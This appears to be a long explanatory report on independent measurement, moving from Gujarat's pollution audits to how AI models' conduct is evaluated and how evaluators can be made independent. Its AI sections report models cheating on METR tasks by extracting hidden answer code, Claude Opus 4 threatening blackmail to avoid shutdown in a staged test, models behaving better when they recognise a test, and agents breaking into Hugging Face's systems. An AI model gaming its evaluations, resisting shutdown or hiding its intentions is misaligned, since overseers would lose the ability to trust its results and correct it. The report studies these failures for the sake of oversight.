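The best evidence comes from outside official statistics. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must send the regulator an annual audit, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for half of the eligible factories, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

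The existing system had several safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. In practice, plants could still look for lenient auditors, and auditors had a strong incentive to be lenient. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than the normal cost of taking and analysing the required samples, so some auditors evidently weren't measuring anything.

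The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 in the reformed system and left 240 in the old one. For plants in the reformed group, the system changed in four ways over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
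- Engineers from independent colleges measured the pollution again, without warning, for a random 20 percent of readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with the repeat measurements earned more, and the least accurate earned less.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also measured some plants under the old system. This let the researchers test whether auditors had been lying, instead of only inferring it from a suspicious pattern.

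Under the old system, 73 percent of the auditors' readings for one pollutant, suspended particulate matter (the fine dust and soot from a factory's boiler), were between three quarters of the legal limit and the limit itself. Only 19 percent of the repeat measurements fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit, compared with 7 percent of the auditors' readings. If factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply, or the government had set a limit they could easily reach, the repeat measurements should also have clustered just below the limit.

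| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for particulates just under the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Repeat measurements in the same range | 19 percent | 14 percent |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeat measurements, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. Even with random assignment, better pay and the threat of a repeat visit, auditors still reported more readings just under the particulate limit than the engineers did.

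In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed group than at the other plants. This counts against the idea that the reform merely attracted more honest people. It also shows that an auditor's qualifications or professional character may reveal little about the figures if one doesn't know who is paying.

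Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey collected nearly 3,000 samples from 408 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because plants discharged cleaner water. The effect on air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. Part of the overall difference comes from extremely high readings at a few plants under the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to about 0.11, but the extreme readings were probably real, since those plants had long records of violations.

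Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of plants had their water or electricity cut off. The auditors could make the figures more accurate by themselves, but making the rivers cleaner also required a regulator that would act on those figures.

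### What made the auditors more honest

The researchers tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A government that moved the auditors' pay to a central fund and did nothing else might see no benefit, because plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment alone might fail if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Repeat visits and better pay also support each other, since a better-paid auditor has more to lose if someone discovers a false reading.

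Some non-experimental evidence bears on the separate parts of the reform. When the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend in the old system. This suggests that auditors needed a reason to be accurate as well as independence from the factory. The timing is persuasive, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also have caused the jump.

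The result fits Tirole's model of supervisors who can take bribes. The repeat visits made a false report riskier, so a plant would have had to pay more for one.

It is less clear how far the result applies to official statistics. A second team can measure the pollutant concentration in a factory's discharge within a couple of weeks, using the same instruments, but it can't easily recount a year's hospital debts. A country also usually has only one statistical office, so researchers can't assign offices at random. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other industries or countries. The research project financed the central fund, and a permanent system would need another source of money that the factories could not use as leverage.

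Auditors in Gujarat changed their behaviour even though nobody rechecked four fifths of their readings. The closest equivalent in official statistics is probably a random audit of the records behind a figure. Eurostat could have picked a few Greek hospitals at random each year and added up their unpaid bills, without recalculating the whole deficit.

### Using a figure that people distrust

Argentina's false inflation index misled the public less than one might expect. In a survey experiment published in 2016, Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied how people there learn from inflation statistics that may be biased. Martinez summarizes the result as evidence that Argentine households interpret such figures in a sophisticated way.

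A household that believed the official index showed only a third of real inflation could read an official 8 percent as about 24. If the figure rose to 10 the next year, the household could conclude that inflation had increased. Cavallo's earlier paper suggests that this adjustment would have worked fairly well, since the official index moved up and down with the online one. The government seems to have made a similar adjustment when it raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012, far more than official inflation would have justified.

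Such a correction requires a roughly constant bias and outside evidence of its size. In Argentina, private and provincial indices supplied that evidence, which may be why the government tried so hard to suppress them. Even perfect knowledge of the bias gives only some protection. Holders of Argentina's inflation-linked bonds could see that the official index was wrong, but their payments still depended on it.

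## Who measures the values and conduct of AI systems today

Most published figures on how well an AI system behaves come from the company that built it, whereas the factories in Gujarat had to hire someone else to measure their pollution. Developers usually publish a system card with each major new model, a long report on the model's abilities, risks and behaviour in tests. The developer chooses the tests, runs them, pays for them and decides which results to publish.

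### How developers rate their own models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed cards. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the model "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit", ahead of three other Claude models. An aligned model is roughly one that does what its developer and users intend, without deceiving or harming people.

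*Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's method, describes how the company scores the behaviour of AI models. People write roughly 1,150 descriptions of situations in which a model might misbehave. An investigator model acts these out with the tested model in about 2,300 sessions. The investigator can play the user, invent the results of the tested model's actions, or rewind a conversation and try something else. A separate judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions, including honesty and safety.

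Paying people to read thousands of long conversations for every new model would be expensive, so some automation is sensible. But Anthropic's judges are Claude models, which might favour Claude. The company tested this by telling judges that Claude had written a transcript and checking whether the scores rose. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, one older model showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 changed their scores by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

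This test can only detect favouritism that depends on knowing who wrote the transcript. If similar training has left both the judge and the tested model unable to recognise a subtle kind of flattery, the judge will give flattering answers high marks no matter who it thinks wrote them, and the measured favouritism will be zero. Claude's review of the alignment assessment, included in one of Anthropic's cards, has the same weakness.

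A rival has less reason than a model's own developer to judge the model leniently. In 2025 Anthropic ran its alignment tests on its own models and on those of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It found no model from either company "egregiously misaligned", but it had some concerns about misuse and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in every model except OpenAI's o3. The result for o3 suggests that Anthropic did not design the tests to favor its own models. But rivals still share an interest in convincing the public that AI is safe enough to sell.

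Self-measurement can also exaggerate bad behaviour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Most news coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. In July 2025, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised many tests of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions.

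The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the companies instead of their models. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic got the highest overall grade, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies don't appoint the graders. But Anthropic led partly because it was relatively transparent, so a company may be able to improve its grade by publishing more about itself without improving its models' behavior.

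### Measuring moral competence

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A moral dilemma has no ground truth, meaning an agreed right answer like the label "cat" for a photograph of a cat. If the benchmark's designers use the majority opinion of a thousand people instead, the score shows how often the system agrees with that majority. LaCroix and Luccioni would rather talk about values than ethics, because that makes it natural to ask whose values a system has.

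The objection is very strong against a single score for ethics but weaker against narrower measures, such as how often a system falsely tells users it has run a check. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a lie, but people with quite different moral theories can often agree on that.

Researchers have since tried to measure how a model reasons as well as which verdict it reaches. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticised existing tests for pointing out the morally relevant facts in advance and for scoring only the final verdict. They also found that the tests rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information. Their own method scores five skills:

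- finding the morally relevant features of a situation
- judging how much each one matters
- giving moral reasons for them
- combining them into a coherent judgment
- recognising what information is missing

Researchers tested six models. On standard short scenarios, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people, so the comparison depended on the choice of scenario.

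*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the first of those skills. It made morally irrelevant changes to cases and asked eight models to list the features that mattered. The changes significantly affected how many features the models listed, but apparently had little effect on the meaning of the lists. The method needs neither human answers nor an AI judge, so it avoids having Claude grade Claude. But a model that overlooks the same important fact every time would also look stable.

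Consistency tests also need no ground truth. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests for transitivity, the rule that someone who puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above comfort should also put honesty above comfort. US public research grants and the University of Missouri supported the work, so neither the money nor the choice of test came from a developer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes checking the structure of a model's judgments before anyone decides what the model ought to value. A model with terrible priorities could pass if it applied them consistently, so such tests are better at exposing incoherence than at identifying good conduct.

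The same paper reports that Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which means producing them for the right reasons. A test that looks only at answers can't tell a competent model from one that imitates moral language, which they call the facsimile problem. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they also warn that one model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints, so its score may depend on which viewpoint the question happens to prompt.

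### One model, several scores

Two recent tests show how much the choice of method can matter even where right answers exist. Both measure models' capabilities rather than their morals.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

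| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon, hours | 95 percent confidence interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. Each way of treating cheated tasks suits a slightly different question. Someone using the model to write software might count a cheated task as a failure, while someone worried about what the model could do to a security system might not. A measurer who wanted a flattering or alarming figure could have published only one of the three and defended that choice.

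The other case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles run by the ARC Prize Foundation. In September 2026 the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the information available to the model. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers. The higher one used features that OpenAI had designed for managing that information. OpenAI claimed that Astra had saturated the benchmark. The higher score is arguably fairer to customers who will use those features, but the standard harness is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

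Astra's score moved by 37 points without anyone having to falsify anything. A moral test involves all these choices about method, as well as the choice of what counts as a good answer.

### Influence on outside measurers

Developers can also influence tests that someone else runs. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

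This gives an advantage even if all the versions are equally good. If random error moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. This is the simplest Goodhart effect, in which selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors.

The leaderboard's organisers disputed several of the paper's figures. They said that pre-release testing was open to developers generally and helped them learn what people prefer. New votes after release should also gradually correct a lucky score, but they won't remove an advantage that a developer gained by using repeated tests to learn what voters on that site like. The critics also had a stake in the dispute, since several worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard.

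FrontierMath shows how money can complicate a test with verifiable answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built this set of difficult mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI, which could see most of the problems and solutions. The public learned about the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems. A contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

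Epoch apologised for the secrecy. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that it was preparing a set OpenAI couldn't see. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent. That doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one announced, and Epoch used a newer set of problems and possibly less computing power. But outsiders couldn't rule out cheating either, and they had very little way to check whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

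### The held-out reward model

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, an AI model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They adjust the chatbot until the reward model gives its answers high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, clearly shows what a separate measure can reveal. It examines when this training stops improving the answers.

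Asking people to rate answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those comparisons. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against a proxy while tracking the gold model's scores, which they did not use in the optimization.

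The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. In the simpler of their two methods, the chatbot writes many answers and the proxy picks the best. The gain in the gold score closely followed this formula:

gold gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, for example, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the formula has the logarithm of d inside the brackets instead of d. Larger proxies trained on more comparisons produced larger gains before the decline.

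The proxy score alone would have suggested that the chatbot was still improving. The gold model could show when to stop because nobody was optimizing against it. But it was only a stand-in for human judgment, and would presumably have failed in its own way if it had become the target. The same could happen slowly in practice if a company releases whichever version does best on its held-out test. Each release selects on that test, so after many releases it is no longer really held out.

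*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) later found that scoring answers with several reward models at once reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the models sometimes made the same mistakes. That is a good reason to worry about a judge from the same family as the model it judges. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research's work with OpenAI, reports that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to reward over what users or OpenAI's leaders have asked for.

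METR credits OpenAI with basing no part of the reward on the reasoning a model writes before answering, so that training is less likely to teach the model to hide its intentions.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and may behave better then than at other times, whereas a factory in Gujarat could not tell which readings an engineer would repeat. Apollo Research says its joint work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

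This makes a clean result hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an outsider testing a finished model doesn't have.

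### Embedded evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pressure for outside scrutiny grew, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

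According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication as of 5 October because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports. OpenAI was also helping to write the rules for those measuring its systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, had already described OpenAI's list of four areas for outsiders to examine and seven principles for doing so, including time to fix problems before publication.

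The arrangements announced since then differ widely:

| Evaluator | Company | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
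| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, examining whether models could covertly work against their developers | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysing models' internal workings during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

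The first two rows come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Most of the OpenAI terms come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the terms at length. METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to examine misbehaviour in one large training run. The company chose the evaluator in every case.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its risk assessments. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and it published two more reviews on 20 October and 5 November.

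OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody could read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. It also can't publish what they say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the evaluation teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest too.)

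Some of the limits are less damaging than they sound, because Apollo can say which questions it couldn't answer and when OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers can discount the conclusions accordingly. But none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is one of the main things an insider could find out.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they examine, a condition Accenture seems to fail. The letter also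 asks that evaluators have full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

Nonprofits depend on donors, many of whom have some connection to the industry. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 OpenAI employees donated 6 percent of Transluce's revenue and Anthropic employees donated 32 percent, all without conditions. The companies gave nothing. This unusually precise disclosure lets readers see possible conflicts of interest. For example, a donor who owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.

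In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the forum's members share funders and that people move between the member organisations and the companies. The head of one member organisation used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* argues that the forum's conflict-of-interest standard does not cover recent employment or pending job offers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which may partly fill that gap.

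Shared funders and careers don't show that anyone softened a finding, and a field this small has few experts who never worked for a developer. Bak-Coleman's more serious point is that no conflict-of-interest rule can remove the wish to be invited back, and there is some evidence for it. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They said the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. They also said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions and stood by their findings.

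The contract for testing GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI more direct power over what METR could publish. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions or tone. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and it advised against treating the evaluation as robust oversight.

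### Government institutes and audit laws

The UK's AI Security Institute comes closest to a statistical office. The government funds it and appoints its leaders, and it can publish criticism of the field, as it did with the scheming tests. But it largely depends on developers choosing to give it early access, while a statistical office can usually demand data by law.

The United States tried delegating some AI testing to a private company. In 2025, Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that it would help the government's AI safety institute design tests and would run them for developers. Developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones. Later that year Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale.

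Federal policy still relies on companies' promises. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026, committing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page document doesn't specify how the reviews should work, Reuters reports. It leaves the companies to appoint the evaluator and decide who pays and what becomes public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as partly fulfilling this commitment.

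Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. From 2028, the law will require developers that build the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits test compliance, so a developer that followed its safety procedures could pass even if its models behaved badly. The developer also hires the auditor, as audited firms did in the old Gujarat system.

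MINT Research also describes a pilot that hides the test from the optimizer. Researchers at Google DeepMind write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" under the arrangement. This stops a developer from training on the questions but doesn't affect who hires the evaluator.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed other solutions. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from injury lawsuits. That protection would make a certificate very valuable, and if several bodies offered one, developers could look for the most lenient body. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, but Gujarat's regulator also certified its auditors, and many of them still reported false readings.

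## What an independent measure of moral indicators for AI would require

A statistical office for AI would have to measure both how AI systems behave and what happens to the moral attitudes and practices of the people who use them.

The design proposed here is inferred from the failures of statistical offices and from recent experiments on AI systems, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

### Protections that carry over from statistics

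| Requirement | Failure that motivates it |
|---|---|
| No developer or government can appoint or dismiss the head alone | Argentina replaced the official who ran its price index, and the US president dismissed the labor statistics chief over a weak report |
| The money comes from a common pool | Factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors, who reported false readings |
| The measurer can take source data directly | Greece's statistical service did not know what public hospitals owed |
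| The measurer decides on methods, and publishes old and new series side by side | Argentina's economy minister held back an updated price index |
| Release dates are fixed in advance | The US tax agency postponed figures on new tax breaks in an election year |
| A second measurer works elsewhere with its own money | Argentine provinces that relied on federal money stopped publishing price indices |
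| The law protects staff after publication | Greek courts convicted Georgiou over how he had released a figure that Eurostat accepted |

Georgiou lists control over the head's reappointment and pay, as well as dismissal, among the powers that make a statistical office dependent. A head who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it, so a single long term would be safer. A panel from the legislature, the courts and the universities could appoint the head, as long as neither ministers nor developers held a majority. Ministers' influence needs to be limited too, because governments use AI systems themselves and may want their own country's companies to succeed.

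Georgiou's list of dependencies also includes sharing a building with the policy-making body and relying on it for computers. Embedded evaluators at AI companies probably do both. Their access is valuable, but people who work beside a company's engineers for months may start to think like them. The measurer could send staff in for short periods and have colleagues outside the company write the conclusions.

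To fund the measurer, every developer above a certain size could pay a levy into a common fund, with the amount fixed several years ahead so that no company could withdraw its money after a bad result. But if one company supplied 60 percent of the fund, its threat to move abroad would put pressure on the measurer, so the law should cap each company's share and let public money cover the rest. The levy also shouldn't vary with current revenue, because the measurer would then gain whenever AI companies sold more.

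The measurer would need the model itself, to run tests the developer hasn't seen, and logs of real conversations, to check whether the model behaves the same way outside tests. It would also need training records, which show what the model learned from and how many versions the developer tried. Published scores don't come with a list of the versions that lost, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, can only calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a claim no longer holds, given an assumption about how alike the versions were. A measurer with the training records could count the versions.

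Such access is risky because logs contain private conversations and a thief could misuse a stolen model. The measurer would have to work on secure computers and take away results instead of raw data. The developer shouldn't run the model for the measurer, because the developer could then record every test question.

Designing a moral test involves so many choices that control over methods may matter even more than it does for price statistics. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varied how each story was told and how the question was asked, while keeping the moral conflict the same. The judgments of four models were fairly robust to superficial changes but highly sensitive to the narrator's point of view. A developer that chose the point of view could probably change its own score. An independent measurer could tell each story from several points of view and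 publish how much the judgments varied.

Whenever the measurer changed a test, it would run the old and new versions on the same models for at least a year, even though this would double the work.

Developers choose when to launch a model, so a measurer that published only at launch would be following their timetable. If it published only quarterly, a model could be on sale for almost three months before anyone saw its results. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a first result a fixed number of days after every launch and a fuller one each quarter.

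The second measurer might need to repeat only a random tenth of the tests, provided it wrote its own questions and used different AI models to grade the answers. If both offices used the same grader, its mistakes would appear in both sets of results.

After publication, a developer could sue for defamation or disclosure of trade secrets. The law should block such suits over figures and explanations that staff produced in good faith, and provide for the staff's legal costs if someone sues anyway. Developers should still be free to demand corrections and publish their own calculations.

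### Keeping the test out of training and selection

Unlike a statistical office, a body that measures AI systems needs a rule that keeps all test items and scores out of model training and selection.

The rule has to cover more than exact copies of the questions. In their study of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

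Selection can inflate a score even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all equally good, and random error with a standard deviation of 2 points affects each score. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best scorer will therefore look better than average by about:

1.87 × 2 ≈ 3.7 points

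The developer can release that version and advertise a real test result, even though the model is no better than the other 19. Singh and colleagues showed on a small scale how easily this happens by entering the same model in Chatbot Arena twice without saying so. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

The figure of 3.7 assumes that the versions' errors are unrelated. In practice, versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, and an error they all share gives none of them an advantage. If r is the correlation between their errors, the average inflation is:

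1.87 × 2 × √(1 − r)

Yang and Chen measured such correlations among five versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model. Across all questions pooled, the correlation was 0.90, which would cut the inflation in the example to 1.2 points. But each version's score was the equally weighted average of two tests, one with 1,319 mathematics questions and the other with 14,042 general knowledge questions. The mathematics test produced 91 percent of the random error in the score, and the versions agreed less on it. The correlation for the score was only 0.46, which would put the inflation at 2.7 points.

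Even that figure depends on the method. The correlation was 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the knowledge test's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample. A moral index that averaged a short test of deception with a long test of courtesy could have a similar weakness, with most of its random error coming from the deception test.

Real versions usually differ in quality, so selecting the top scorer also tends to pick a better version. If true quality in the example also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently of the errors, the winner would score about 5.3 points above average, and half of that would be real. But a developer can make this selection with its own tests. If the measurer then tested the released version on new questions, the half due to luck would, on average, disappear from the published figure.

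The rule becomes harder to enforce after the first publication, because a developer can use a published score to choose its next model. The measurer can't publish a score without the developer seeing it, but it can limit the damage by testing only released models and replacing its questions regularly. It can publish retired questions so that critics can see what was on the test. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and the same requirement would suit any official test.

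The measurer should also be wary of rankings. Yang and Chen examined another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, in 394 cases where one model ranked directly above another. In 391 of them, the difference lacked statistical support, even assuming that nobody had hidden any versions.

### Who grades the answers

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI judges favour models from their own family. It used four families of openly available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Each family judged every pairing of the four families' answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model graded its own answers.

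To separate bias from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers. Yi's answers got 49.7 percent support from the Yi judge and 42.1 percent from the other three. By this measure all four judges favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for everyone else's made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi hardly biased at all, mostly because Qwen's answers were better.

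This method can detect favouritism even when the judge doesn't know who wrote an answer, which Anthropic's check could not do because it relied on telling judges that Claude had written a transcript. Much of the favouritism seems to come from familiarity. Judges found text from their own model family easier to predict, and the estimated favouritism fell by 61 percent after the researchers adjusted for this.

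Models' bias towards their own answers may be worse on moral questions, because moral conduct offers fewer criteria that a judge can verify easily. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, a test of health advice, though Llama models showed no strong favouritism. Bias was comparatively low on easily verified criteria, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

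Excluding a developer's own models from the judging would not be enough. According to *Preference Leakage* (2025), judges also favour "student" models, which learned from data the judge generated, and this bias is hard to detect on subjective questions. Since one company can train its model on another's output, the measurer would need the training records to know which judges were related to the model under test.

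People could grade a random sample of answers as a check, but they don't always agree either. Two language researchers who compared 400 pairs of answers for Awuni and colleagues agreed on 66.5 percent of them. The AI judges also often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. A careful measurer would show the AI judges every pair in both orders and publish how often they disagreed with people.

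### When an AI system changes public attitudes

None of these protections prevents an AI system from influencing the measure indirectly. Even if a survey office were completely independent, an AI system that half the population uses could change what the office's respondents believe.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much AI can change people's opinions. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its lead over the debaters disappeared. Its advantage therefore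 seems to come largely from how much information it can supply. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Chatbots also seem to shift people's moral judgments. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave one chatbot deontological principles, which put moral rules first, and another utilitarian principles, which put overall well-being first. In their first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and their judgments shifted toward its principles. The two groups then differed by 0.90 standard deviations on a deontological scale and 0.98 on a utilitarian one. Two weeks later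 the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered an argument about a particular case without changing their general outlook. But a second experiment found that such shifts also affected people's views on social and political policies.

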